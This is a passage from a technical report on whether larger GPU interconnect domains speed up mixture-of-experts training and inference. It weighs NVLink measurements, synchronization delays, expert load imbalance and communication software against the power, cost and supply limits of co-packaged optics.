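The researchers also ran a test on four GPUs in which expert traffic stayed on NVLink. The traffic took 14.8% of the step, so overlapping all of it with computation could raise throughput by at most 17%. They tried this by splitting each batch in two and computing on one half while sending the other. Throughput rose by 1%, because the communication and the calculations competed for the same parts of the GPU. In another test, across two servers, overlapping communication slowed the experts' calculations by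 23% to 27%. A training system that overlaps most of its communication with computation may therefore still gain from faster links.

### What Nvidia has measured

The cleanest test would train the same model with the same software and GPUs, once in eight-GPU domains and once in 72-GPU domains. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a page of benchmark results for its training software, does not include this comparison, and all its current training results come from 72-GPU racks.

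Comparisons between GPU generations don't separate the effect of a larger domain from that of a faster chip. Nvidia advertises that GB200 NVL72 trains Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast at 512 GPUs, apparently compared with its previous generation, Hopper. By Xu and colleagues' figures, a B200 has 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the faster chip could account for the whole improvement.

Nvidia's choice of layouts is better evidence. These are its published results for GB300 racks with the August 2026 software, where each domain has 72 GPUs:

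| Model | GPUs | Expert group | Pipeline stages | Trillion operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 32 | 2 | 1,635 |
| Qwen3 235B | 256 | 32 | 4 | 1,306 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 256 | 64 | 1 | 1,281 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 16 | 1 | 1,077 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 128 | 64 | 1 | 748 |

For DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, Nvidia's engineers used expert groups that spanned less than half the domain. They had used groups of 64 on GB200s, but a GB300 has more memory and can hold more experts. They chose smaller groups once memory allowed it, which suggests that this model would gain little from a domain of 576. However, none of these runs used more than 256 GPUs, and the modelling studies find the largest gains in clusters of many thousands.

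The 858 trillion operations of Olmo-core's eight-GPU domains and Nvidia's 1,635 trillion are not directly comparable, because the model and the software also affect speed. In the table, DeepSeek-V3 runs more than twice as fast by this measure as DeepSeek-V4 Flash on identical racks. Software made an even larger difference in JAX, a common training framework, where Nvidia reports that six months of improvements made DeepSeek-V3 train nearly ten times as fast at the same scale of 256 GPUs.

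Nvidia also increased a DeepSeek-V3 run from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, and each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed. Both runs spanned several racks, so the scale-out network carried the extra traffic with almost no loss of speed. The result is less impressive if the batch grew with the cluster, because each GPU would then have had as much computation as before to overlap with the traffic.

Future chips may need larger domains more than current ones do. Sul and colleagues note that Vera Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit computing speed of a GB300, but they put its scale-up bandwidth at only 1.67 times the GB300's, while Nvidia's own figures put it at twice. With either figure, communication takes a larger share of each training step.

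### Running finished models

Large domains have a clearer advantage when a company serves a finished model. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports measurements from May 2026 on two systems with closely related Blackwell chips. At 125 tokens per second per user, the 72-GPU rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as eight-GPU servers. SemiAnalysis puts the rack's cost at $2.21 per GPU-hour and the servers' at $1.95, so each token cost about a quarter as much on the rack. It attributes the difference to NVLink being fast enough for communication to finish while the GPUs calculate, which a 50 GB/s Ethernet connection is not.

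The advantage depends strongly on how fast each user receives tokens. SemiAnalysis later compared B200s with GB300 racks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The racks produced 2.4 times as many tokens per chip at 96 tokens per second per user, but the B200s produced 15% more at 159. The two systems used different chips as well as different domains.

In some conditions domain size makes no difference at all. Nvidia lists results for DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and dividing each total by the number of GPUs gives:

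| System | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|
| 288 GB300s in NVL72 racks | 8,661 |
| Eight B300s in one server | 8,791 |
| 72 GB200s in one NVL72 rack | 6,752 |
| Eight B200s in one server | 7,323 |

These are presumably results for very large batches with no tight limit on response time, where wider expert groups have little to save.

All these measurements stop at 72 GPUs. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for larger domains. Three of its four authors also wrote the Lightmatter training paper. It simulates prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt before it starts to answer. The simulated optical systems have domains of up to 1,152 GPUs and four times the bandwidth of the copper systems, and the simulation does not account for extra delay in the links.

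For a model resembling DeepSeek-R1 on B300s, the optical system was at best 2.6 times as fast with 1,000-token prompts, 2.2 times with 8,000, 2.9 times with 128,000 and 2.3 times with a million. The 1,000- and 8,000-token runs used at most 72 GPUs, so those gains come entirely from the higher bandwidth.

Domain size matters for long prompts, when an operator adds GPUs to get an answer sooner. The authors' figures for a batch of 64 prompts, each of 128,000 tokens, show what happens when the work leaves the rack:

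| | Computation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs, copper | 56.1 s | 20.3 s |
| 288 GPUs, copper within racks | 14.3 s | 35.5 s |
| 288 GPUs, one optical domain | 14.3 s | 2.3 s |

Using four times as many GPUs cuts computation time to a quarter, but communication then takes most of the time in the copper system. Part of the optical system's advantage comes from its fourfold bandwidth, but even if that applied to every link, it would only reduce 35.5 seconds to about nine. The rest comes from keeping all 288 GPUs in one domain.

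The paper's largest gains, of more than eight times, are misleading because they compare one optical domain of 1,152 GPUs with two domains of 576 GPUs each, joined by a slow network. At 576 GPUs, where both systems fit in a single domain, the optical system is only about 1.3 times as fast. By these ratios, the two joined domains take longer to read the prompts than one of them would alone, so an operator would leave the second out or give it other work.

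Faster prefill also helps a whole service less than it helps a single batch. In the paper's simulation of 72 GPUs answering a stream of requests, 48 GPUs read prompts in groups of eight and 24 wrote answers. The higher bandwidth shortened the longest waits for a first token by 12% to 20%, but throughput rose by only 1% to 4%. Prompts reached the 24 writing GPUs sooner and crowded them, so each answer came out more slowly and the total time hardly changed.

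### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training with inference. The model generates many answers (called rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Faster generation therefore shortens training, even if pretraining runs no faster.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that Nvidia raised the throughput of the whole process by 20% by keeping every expert group inside one GB200 rack, compared with letting groups spread over several racks. Both placements used the same chips, so this is closer to a controlled test than any of the comparisons between generations. But Nvidia got the gain by placing the work better within 72-GPU domains. A 576-GPU domain would make careful placement less necessary and add speed only for groups too large for one rack.

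Larger domains may help rollouts most near the end of a round, when only the longest answers remain and training often has to wait for them. The batches are then small, so each GPU spends much of its time loading expert weights from memory, and spreading the experts over more GPUs could finish the round sooner. Earlier in the round, while thousands of answers are in progress, the batches are large and the MLPerf results suggest little gain.

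## What still slows a large domain when bandwidth is plentiful?

Faster links shorten only the time data spends travelling. GPUs also wait for one another, and most estimates of how much a larger domain would speed up training omit this waiting. Devraj and colleagues, at Cornell University, call it the synchronization tax and calculate that it grows with the size of the domain. Uneven work among experts adds more waiting, and communication software written for eight-GPU servers wastes some of a rack's bandwidth. Engineers have recently recovered much of the performance lost to those two problems, but the synchronization tax has proved harder to remove.

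### Measuring the wait

Devraj and colleagues recorded about 293,000 collectives while fine-tuning four language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs. Each domain had at most eight GPUs, all of the same type. The clocks in different GPUs' records did not agree, so the researchers could not compare arrival times directly. They compared durations instead. All the GPUs leave a collective at almost the same moment, so the GPU that spends the least time inside it must have arrived last:

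wait of one GPU = its time in the collective − the shortest time of any GPU in the group

If one GPU spends 900 microseconds in an exchange and the last to arrive spends 500, the first has waited 400 microseconds.

GPUs with identical work arrived at the same communication step hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU domain running the largest model on the newest chip, the first GPU to arrive at a tensor-parallel reduce-scatter spent a median of 40% of the communication time waiting. Reduce-scatter is the half of an all-reduce in which GPUs add up their partial results. GPUs wait much less in the other half, the all-gather, because it follows almost immediately and they have little time to drift apart. The 40% figure therefore does not apply to a whole training step.

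To find the cause, the researchers traced each GPU's operations back to the previous collective, when all the GPUs had last finished together, and looked for the operation whose duration differed most between the first GPU to arrive and the last. Matrix multiplications accounted for 78% of the difference and attention for another 15%. When the researchers inserted delays of known length, they detected them with this method.

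The uneven times are surprising because every GPU multiplies matrices of the same size. Hardware counters on four A100s showed that the GPUs did the same amount of work, but the slower ones had more idle cycles and slightly lower clock speeds. The slowest GPU kept changing, so replacing a bad chip would not help. Only one workload had a GPU that arrived last more than half the time.

### Fixing the clock speeds

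Each GPU adjusts its own clock speed as it runs. Devraj and colleagues fixed four A100s at the same speed and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. This reduced the time the GPUs spent waiting but did not eliminate it. Low clock speeds reduced waiting the most, but they slowed training by up to 14%, so they lost more time than they saved.

Operators can improve performance when the same GPUs are always slow. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of AMD's MI300X servers, found that hotter GPUs ran slower and held back the cooler ones, and that changing how the server distributed power raised performance by up to 6%. Devraj and colleagues did not find that the same GPUs were consistently slow on Nvidia's chips.

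### Why the wait grows with the domain

A larger group is more likely to include an unusually slow GPU. Suppose each GPU has a 1% chance of a long delay before a collective. At least one GPU is then late 8% of the time in a group of eight, 52% of the time in a group of 72, and almost 100% of the time in a group of 576.

The length of the wait depends on how the delays vary. For example, suppose each GPU's delay averages 10 microseconds and follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. The slowest of n GPUs is then late, on average, by:

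10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) microseconds

| GPUs that must wait for one another | Average delay of the slowest | Average wait per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 µs | 17 µs |
| 72 | 49 µs | 39 µs |
| 576 | 69 µs | 59 µs |
| 1,152 | 76 µs | 66 µs |

Each doubling adds about seven microseconds, so the wait grows with the logarithm of the group's size. Devraj and colleagues use a formula that grows the same way:

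average wait = s × [μ + σ × (0.577 + ln(n/4))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the computation times, and μ and σ are constants fitted to the slowest GPU in groups of four. The researchers chose this formula as a cautious estimate. A distribution with more extreme delays fit their measurements somewhat better and would make the wait grow faster.

### What the tax does to a design

The researchers added this formula to ASTRA-sim, a widely used simulator of multi-GPU systems, and simulated training Llama 3 70B on H200s. They required communication to take no more than 12% of each training step. To meet that limit, a 72-GPU domain needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as the simulator had calculated without the tax.

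More bandwidth shortens transfers but not waiting. If waiting takes up 70% of the time allowed for communication, the transfers have to fit into the other 30%, which requires about 3.3 times the bandwidth they would need without waiting. Allowing slightly more time for communication can greatly reduce this multiplier. In a similar calculation for the total capacity of a domain's switches, waiting multiplied the required capacity by 10 when communication was allowed 11% of the time, by 5.6 at 12%, and by only 1.6 at 20%.

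In the same study, the best domain for a fixed switch capacity of 518 terabytes per second, about four times that of a Vera Rubin rack, had 56 GPUs with the tax and 96 without it. Each GPU in the smaller domain would get 1.7 times as much bandwidth as each GPU in the larger one. But communication time changed little near the optimum, so a somewhat larger domain would not be much worse.

Faster chips could make the tax more important. From the A100 to the H100, differences in computation time shrank much less than computation time did. If that trend continues, an eightfold increase in computing speed would only cut the differences by about half. Communication's share of the training step would then be 2.1 times what a simulation without the tax predicts.

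### Does the tax rule out larger domains?

All the direct measurements of waiting come from domains of eight GPUs or fewer, none of them Blackwells. Devraj and colleagues checked part of the formula on a larger job, which used up to 128 A100s in 32 servers. Constants fitted to four GPUs predicted the spread of computation times across all 128 well. This supports the predicted growth in uneven computation, but the test didn't measure the wait inside a large domain because each server was a separate domain of four GPUs.

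The simulated model, Llama 3 70B, also gains little from a large domain because it has no experts and the main simulations used tensor groups of four. With groups of eight and about the switch capacity of a Vera Rubin rack, the simulator selected a domain of only 32 GPUs without the tax and 24 with it. With groups of 16, the tax made no difference at that capacity. An MoE model that spreads its experts over 64 GPUs would have to send expert traffic over the slower network if its domains were this small.

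A 576-GPU domain need not run any collective across all 576 GPUs, but the paper reports that delays spread between small groups. In its Llama 3 70B runs, two tensor-parallel groups of four GPUs each also exchanged model weights with each other. The group without the slowest GPU still had 92% to 97% of the other group's median delay.

But the delays spread because the groups kept exchanging data within each step, which groups can avoid even when they share a domain. Nine expert groups of 64 could share a 576-GPU domain and combine their gradients only once per step. Each GPU would then wait mostly for the slowest GPU in its own group of 64, just as it would in separate racks. Expanding an expert group from 64 to 256 GPUs would lengthen each wait, by about 14 microseconds in the example above.

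Measurements on Nvidia's racks so far show no large penalty from widening a group. Sul and colleagues timed MoE layers of four shapes on GB300s by the slowest GPU in the group, so their results include the time other GPUs spend waiting for it. With 4,096 tokens per GPU, the forward pass ranged from 6% faster to 7% slower when the group grew from 16 GPUs to 64. The wider group leaves fewer experts on each GPU, which may have hidden some extra waiting. Waiting is a good reason to keep groups no wider than a model needs, but a weak argument against putting several groups in one domain.

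### Uneven work among experts

Devraj and colleagues' formula applies to GPUs with equal work. With expert parallelism, the work is also unequal, because the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. The GPU that holds the popular experts finishes last, and the rest of the group waits.

*ISER-MoE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, measured the imbalance between GPUs while DeepSeek-V4-Pro read prompts. The model has 384 experts in each MoE layer. Imbalance here means the number of tokens sent to experts on the busiest GPU divided by the average for all GPUs.

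| GPUs in the expert group | Experts per GPU | Average imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 48 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 24 | 1.84 |
| 24 | 16 | 2.24 |

When a GPU holds 96 experts, differences in their load largely even out. With 16, a few heavily used experts can overload it. The slowdown is proportionally smaller than the imbalance, because part of a layer's running time does not depend on the busiest GPU's load. Peng and colleagues derived a running time per layer of 513 + 1,051 × imbalance, in microseconds, from timings of eight GB200s. An imbalance of 1.44 gives about 2,030 microseconds, compared with 1,560 for perfectly even work (an imbalance of 1).

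The widest expert groups are the hardest to balance. When a GPU holds several experts, the less popular ones can offset a popular one, but a 576-GPU domain could give each expert in a 256-expert model its own GPU. In training traces of a model with 128 experts per layer, *TopoEP* (2026) found that a few experts received several times the average number of tokens. If each expert had its own GPU, the whole group would wait for the busiest one.

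Developers already train the router to spread tokens more evenly, but this balances the load over time, not in every micro-batch. A common remedy is to put extra copies of popular experts on other GPUs, but the placement is based on recent traffic and soon goes out of date. *TopoEP* reports that 16% to 20% of the eight busiest experts change from one micro-batch to the next. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that placements based on past traffic could make the imbalance worse.

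Wei and colleagues instead rebalance every layer for every micro-batch:

1. The router chooses experts, and the GPUs share the resulting token counts.
2. Every GPU calculates the same plan for copying busy experts.
3. GPUs with popular experts send copies of the weights to spare memory on less busy GPUs.
4. Tokens go to either the original or a copy.
5. In the backward pass, the copies return their gradients to the original, so the model learns as it would have without them.

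The tests used 128 and 256 GPUs in racks of 64, with each expert group inside one rack. Across training and prompt-reading tests, imbalance fell from 1.30–4.01 to 1.01–1.04. Training throughput rose by 42% on average, reaching 94.6% of the throughput with perfectly even routing. These figures imply that uneven routing had been reducing training throughput by about a third.

Rebalancing increased speed by only 9.6% in a production run with expert groups of 32. The run reached about 92% of the speed it would have had with perfectly even routing, compared with about 84% without rebalancing. The smaller groups may partly explain the smaller gain, but the model and training software also differed.

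Rebalancing this often is practical only over very fast links. One expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 37 megabytes in 4-bit form, so sending a copy takes 41 microseconds at 900 gigabytes per second. Over a network card at 100 gigabytes per second, it would take about 370 microseconds, nearly as long as the 433 microseconds that Peng and colleagues calculate for all of a GPU's routed-expert work in one layer. A larger domain therefore allows wider groups, which are less balanced, but it also provides the links needed to balance them.

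In a wide group, the GPU that owns a popular expert may have to send it to many others. Wei and colleagues have some of the receiving GPUs pass the expert on. Peng and colleagues have the NVLink switch copy it, so each byte leaves the owner only once. When a single GPU fed the switch, however, the total output stayed at about 2 terabytes per second, or only 127 gigabytes per second for each of 16 receivers. Peng and colleagues therefore have several GPUs each send part of the expert.

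Peng and colleagues removed 98% to 99% of the excess load when they replayed recorded traffic for groups of up to 24 GPUs. Throughput rose by 7% to 17% on eight GB300s that only processed prompts, but output rose by less than 2% for a complete service that also generated answers on an NVL72 rack.

### Software written for small domains

Communication software adds its own fixed delays. A GPU must confirm that data from another GPU has arrived before using it. Many programs do this with a barrier, at which every GPU signals the others and waits for all their signals. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zürich and Nvidia, measured more than one microsecond per barrier on GB200s. Many all-reduce programs use two barriers.

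Shen and colleagues removed the barriers. In one method, the sender puts a small flag in the same write as the data. In another, the receiver fills its buffer with a value that real data never contains and watches for it to change. An all-reduce of small messages on four GPUs took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11.0 for the ring method in NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for collectives. This shortened the time between output tokens by 8.7% in a test with Llama 3.1 70B. Training would gain much less because its messages are larger. The Llama 3.1 405B exchange described earlier, with 470 megabytes per GPU, takes more than 500 microseconds at 900 gigabytes per second. Saving nine microseconds would shorten it by less than 2%.

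*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* reports a similar pattern for exchanges between experts. Its software was 1.2 to 3.0 times as fast as DeepSeek's DeepEP library, with the largest gains at small batch sizes.

Training software needed deeper changes. Sul and colleagues compared several programs for running MoE layers on GB300 NVL72 racks. In nearly half the configurations, a plain combination of PyTorch and NCCL beat every specialised alternative. Those alternatives came from an era when expert traffic usually had to cross a network card. Their own program, Mixture-of-Kittens, makes three main changes:

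- As described earlier, GPUs fetch incoming tokens themselves, so signalling stays cheap in large groups.
- Engineers can tune how many tokens a GPU receives before it starts computing. The best number ranged from 512 to 32,768, and the best setting was 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as the worst.
- The GPU manages its own memory buffers without consulting the host processor. Common PyTorch operations took 1.5 to 3 times as long on the rack's host processors as on those of an eight-GPU server.

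In the main benchmark, single MoE layers ran up to 2.37 times as fast as with the best alternative. The gain was usually larger with fewer tokens per GPU, which happens when engineers spread a fixed batch over more chips. At Cursor, where several of the authors work, training throughput on 512 GPUs rose 41%, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU. The engineers changed only the MoE software, and the expert groups had 32 GPUs, less than half a rack. Some companies could therefore gain more by rewriting code for the racks they already have than by buying a larger domain.

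In a domain that spans several racks, the distance between accelerators also slows communication. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a communication library for Huawei's CloudMatrix, whose 384 accelerators fill 12 racks. Every accelerator can reach every other, but the system has two layers of switches, so distant exchanges take longer. Accessing another accelerator's memory took 0.7 microseconds within a server and 2.1 between servers, where bandwidth was also about 12% lower. If software divides an exchange evenly among a chip's cores, the cores with distant partners finish last. Nvidia's planned NVL576 would also have two layers of switches, so its software would probably have to allow for distance too.

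The time needed to map other accelerators' memory for remote access also grows almost in proportion to the number of accelerators. Hu and colleagues do this mapping in the background as soon as a program reserves the memory, usually long before the program sends any data. They also set each core's share of the work according to the distance to its partners. A separate copying engine moves some of the data, because filling the links would otherwise occupy half of the communication cores on each die. With these changes, language-model training ran up to 1.4 times as fast on the same hardware.

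## What would optical links cost in power and money?

With today's co-packaged optics (CPO), optical links between the eight racks of an NVL576 would raise its power use by roughly 10%. At current prices, they might also raise its cost by 30% or more, and training would then have to run at least 1.3 times as fast to recover the added cost. Both estimates assume that every GPU keeps its full bandwidth between racks, which Nvidia has not promised.

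### From picojoules to watts

A Rubin Ultra GPU sends 14.4 terabits per second, so at 5 pJ/bit its links need:

14.4 × 10¹² bits per second × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules = 72 watts

At 20 pJ/bit, the same traffic takes 288 watts. Bernadskiy and colleagues treat 5 pJ/bit as equal to passive copper. They consider 20 pJ/bit infeasible at these bandwidths because the links would take too much power from the processors.

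The 72 or 288 watts covers only the GPU's end of its links. The transceivers at the switch end also send and receive at the full rate, so they need the same power again.

Comparisons of optics with copper often go wrong by confusing the energy used at one end of a link with the energy used by the whole link. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie of SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts copper at 5 pJ/bit for each end, or 10 pJ/bit in total, against 3.2 pJ/bit for a whole link from the start-up Celestial AI. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives 5 pJ/bit for the whole copper link. Copper therefore uses about three times as much energy per bit as Celestial's link by the first count and about 1.6 times as much by the second.

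### How much energy each kind of optics needs

The figures below include the SerDes circuits on the host chip.

| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, about 1 m | 5 pJ/bit | about 5 pJ/bit |
| Pluggable module | 13.5 | 21 |
| Linear pluggable optics (LPO) | 10 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics (CPO) | about 8 | 12 |
| Lightmatter's 3D-stacked optics | | 4.3 |

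The best check on these numbers comes from Meta, which buys optics but doesn't sell them. Patel and colleagues report that Meta found a pluggable module used about 15 watts per 800 Gb/s, while the optical engines (which convert between electricity and light) and lasers in a Broadcom CPO switch used 5.4 watts for the same bandwidth. That is 18.8 and 6.8 pJ/bit, excluding the host's circuits. Kohli and Teissier's figure of 13.5 pJ/bit for pluggables therefore looks too low.

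The two papers give similar figures for the optics in CPO, 6.7 and 7 pJ/bit, but different figures for the SerDes. Kohli and Teissier add a little over 1 pJ/bit because the signal travels only a short distance to the engine. Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5 pJ/bit, arguing that the signal in Broadcom's design still has to cross a large package. Their employer, Lightmatter, benefits from the higher figure because its product is meant to replace this kind of CPO.

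Lightmatter's own figure of 4.3 pJ/bit is a projection. In its design the optical chip lies directly under the processor, so the electrical signal travels less than a tenth of a millimetre. The company gives 2.3 pJ/bit for the optical chip and laser in its current products. The other 2 pJ/bit is an allowance for SerDes, double a published figure for a different circuit.

Some lower figures come from links with many slow channels. Kohli and Teissier describe a Microsoft demonstration that sent data with tiny LEDs and used 3.6 pJ/bit in the module, or about 7 pJ/bit in total. They favour VCSELs, small lasers that shine straight up from the surface of a chip. A prototype optical engine used 0.9 pJ/bit at 108 Gb/s per lane, and they expect a complete link to use about 2 pJ/bit. They estimate 0.75 pJ/bit for slower VCSEL arrays, but nobody has yet shown such a link working.

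An optical link can use a lot of energy even if its modulator, the device that imprints data on the light, is very efficient. Huang and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs give a switching energy below 0.1 pJ/bit for microrings, the tiny silicon loops that Nvidia and Lightmatter use as modulators. Most of the link's energy goes to lasers, signal processing and temperature control. A microring works at one precise wavelength, which drifts by about 0.08 nanometres per degree, and Patel and colleagues say a drift of 0.1 nanometres is enough to ruin its performance. Each ring therefore needs a heater and a control circuit.

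In *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue, without measurements, that such temperature control could cancel the savings from shorter wires. Meta's results don't show whether it does, because that Broadcom switch uses a larger type of modulator that is much less sensitive to heat. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's microring switch uses 4 to 5 watts per 800 Gb/s, slightly less than Broadcom's, but they did not measure it.

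### Nvidia's 20 kilowatts

The estimate that optics would have added 20 kilowatts to Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack comes from Jensen Huang's 2024 keynote speech. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia’s Optical Boogeyman*, reproduce the remark. Nvidia did not publish the calculation, but the number is easy to reconstruct. Each Blackwell GPU sends 7.2 Tb/s, and a typical pluggable module uses about 20 pJ/bit without the host's circuits:

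72 GPUs × 7.2 Tb/s × 20 pJ/bit × 2 ends = 20.7 kilowatts

Pluggable optical modules would have used 20 of the rack's 120 kilowatts. Huang called the copper alternative free. The copper cables themselves use no power, but the SerDes at each end do. A rack with optical modules would have needed SerDes too.

The estimate is for pluggables at Blackwell's bandwidth. With CPO at Meta's 6.8 pJ/bit, the same rack would need about 7 kilowatts for its optics. Vera Rubin has doubled the bandwidth, so its optics would need 14 kilowatts with CPO or 41 with pluggables. In a rack of 180 to 220 kilowatts, CPO would take about 7% of the power.

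### Power for 576 and 1,152 GPUs

In NVL576, only the links between leaf and spine switches would be optical, so data going from one rack to another would cross two optical links and pass through four transceivers. To find the total power, it is enough to count the ends. At full bandwidth, the leaf switches need 14.4 Tb/s of optics for every GPU, and so do the spine switches:

576 × 14.4 Tb/s × 2 ends = 16,589 Tb/s

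Each picojoule per bit therefore adds 16.6 kilowatts. The next table uses both papers' energy figures and assumes that Feynman GPUs have the same bandwidth as Rubin Ultra. The last column covers the case where NVL1152 also uses optical links between GPUs and leaf switches, which would double the number of optical ends.

| Optics | NVL576, light between racks | NVL1152, light between racks | NVL1152, light throughout |
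|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable, 13.5–21 pJ/bit | 224–348 kW | 448–697 kW | |
| LPO, 10–13 | 166–216 kW | 332–431 kW | |
| CPO, 8–12 | 133–199 kW | 265–398 kW | 531–796 kW |
| 3D-stacked, 4.3 | 71 kW | 143 kW | 285 kW |

Eight Vera Rubin racks draw about 1,600 kilowatts. CPO would add 8% to 12% to that, and pluggables 14% to 22%. Rubin Ultra racks will probably draw more, which would lower these shares. The table excludes the internal power of the extra switch chips. About half of the power in the last column is for links that replace copper, so the net increase is smaller than the column shows.

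Using optical links throughout would also heat the GPU package. According to Bernadskiy and colleagues, a CPO link uses 9.7 of its 12 pJ/bit inside the package and the rest in the external laser. At that rate, a GPU's links would produce about 140 watts of heat in the package, compared with 72 watts for copper. Lightmatter's projection is 46 watts.

Scale-out optics need far less power than scale-up optics because their bandwidth is much lower. Patel and colleagues calculate that transceivers would use 17 of the 435 megawatts in a cluster of 200,000 GB300s, or 85 watts per GPU. Pluggable transceivers between the racks of an NVL576 would use up to 600 watts per GPU.

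### What the parts cost

The earlier NVL576, which Patel and colleagues describe as too expensive, used pluggable modules to join GB200 racks through a second layer of NVLink switches. Current prices give a rough idea of the expense. The *CPO Book* assumes $1,000 for an unbranded 1.6 Tb/s module, and each GPU would need nine, counting both ends, for a total of $9,000. But Nvidia would have sold the system complete. With a 60% gross margin on the modules, the buyer would have paid $22,500 per GPU for them, not counting the extra switches.

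The only detailed prices for CPO are for scale-out switches. Patel and colleagues put a 3.2 Tb/s optical engine at about $1,000, including the part that attaches the fibres. Nvidia's Quantum switch handles 115.2 Tb/s, and its engines and lasers cost $35,000 to $40,000, compared with $72,000 for pluggable modules. But after a 60% margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000, which is more than the pluggable modules cost. The buyer also loses bargaining power, because only a few companies sell CPO switches, while many sell interchangeable modules.

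An NVL576 built from Rubin Ultra GPUs needs 28.8 Tb/s of optics per GPU, so the optics of one Quantum switch would serve four GPUs. Putting the cost of those optics in context requires the price of the rest of the cluster. In 2025, Huang said each GPU needed about six transceivers at $1,000 apiece, or about $6,000 per GPU, according to Fierce Network. The *CPO Book* puts transceivers at 60% of networking cost and networking at 15% of the cost of a large GB300 cluster, which makes transceivers 9% of the total. If $6,000 is 9% of the total, the cluster costs about $67,000 per GPU.

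| Optics between racks in an NVL576 | Per GPU | Added to a $67,000 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, cost to the manufacturer | $8,750–10,000 | 13–15% |
| Pluggable modules, market price | $18,000 | 27% |
| CPO, after a 60% margin | $20,000–22,500 | 30–34% |

These are rough numbers. The percentages may be too high, because a Rubin Ultra cluster will probably cost more per GPU than a GB300 cluster. But they also leave out the extra switch chips, which would raise them.

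The price of a scale-out layer gives a high estimate of what that second layer would cost. Patel and colleagues calculate that CPO lowers the cost of a cluster by 3% if the scale-out network keeps three layers, and by up to 7% if it drops to two, so one layer of switches and optics accounts for about 4% of the cluster's cost. That layer carries 0.8 Tb/s per GPU, and the second layer of an NVL576 would carry 18 times as much. At the same price per terabit, it would add about 70% to the cluster's cost, around half of it for optics. Nvidia could charge much less, since it designs the NVLink switches and sets the price of the whole system.

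Some expensive parts add little to the total cost. The fibre that brings laser light to the engine has to preserve the light's polarisation, and Semiconductor Engineering puts its price at about 100 times that of ordinary fibre. But each piece is less than a metre long and costs less than the stronger laser the system would otherwise need.

### Assembly yield and supply

Packaging costs more than the optical engines, according to Patel and colleagues. Nvidia's Spectrum-X switch package measures 110 by 110 millimetres, more than twice the area of a Blackwell package, and has 36 engines soldered to it. Fibres must line up with the engines to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and workers still do much of this by hand.

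As Yi and Wilkerson point out, the yields of the parts multiply. If each of the 36 engines attaches correctly 99% of the time, all 36 succeed in only 70% of packages, compared with 96% if each attaches correctly 99.9% of the time. A failed package can also mean losing a costly switch chip. If Nvidia had to scrap three packages in ten, each good one would cost 43% more to make. Nvidia avoids most of this loss because the switch needs only 32 of the engines.

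Another remedy is to make the engines detachable. Nvidia's Quantum switch already mounts them in small removable groups, so a bad engine need not ruin the package. Many engineers call this near-packaged optics. The electrical path is a little longer than in CPO, so the link is less efficient. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, reports that analysts expect such products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

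Supply may limit the volume of CPO switches as much as price does. According to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, Nvidia has begun shipping Spectrum-X CPO switches to selected partners, and Broadcom is still shipping in limited numbers. 许, in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*, reports that the market research firm TrendForce doubts CPO will expand quickly in 2027 and 2028 because few suppliers can make optical engines in volume, silicon-photonics factories take a long time to build, and CPO competes with AI chips for the same advanced packaging lines. Tu (2026), in *CPO nears mass production*, also lists the supply of light sources, test equipment and materials as constraints.

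Scale-up would require far more optical engines than the industry has made so far. One NVL576 would need nine 3.2 Tb/s engines per GPU, or 5,184 in all. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches in 2026. If each had as much optical capacity as a Quantum switch, their engines would be enough for only 70 to 100 NVL576 systems. Nvidia will have little reason to cut prices while engines are this scarce.

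### Do optics save on cooling?

Bernadskiy and colleagues reply that copper has hidden costs, because a tightly packed rack needs expensive cooling and power equipment. Spreading the same GPUs over several ordinary racks would make the heat easier to remove, though it would not reduce the total.

The argument applies only partly to Nvidia's plans. NVL576 still uses copper between the GPUs and their leaf switches, so each rack holds 72 GPUs, as today's racks do. The saving exists only relative to the denser Kyber rack. NVL1152 would use Kyber racks, so if it keeps copper inside them, customers would pay for both the density and the optics. Nvidia could spread the GPUs out only if it used optical links throughout.

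Packing processors densely also appears to be worth the cost. Nvidia's newest CPU rack holds 256 CPUs, close enough together to connect with copper. Patel and colleagues conclude that Nvidia saved more by avoiding optics than it spent on the extra cooling. GPUs have far more network bandwidth than these CPUs, so optics for them would cost correspondingly more.

### How much speedup would repay the cost?

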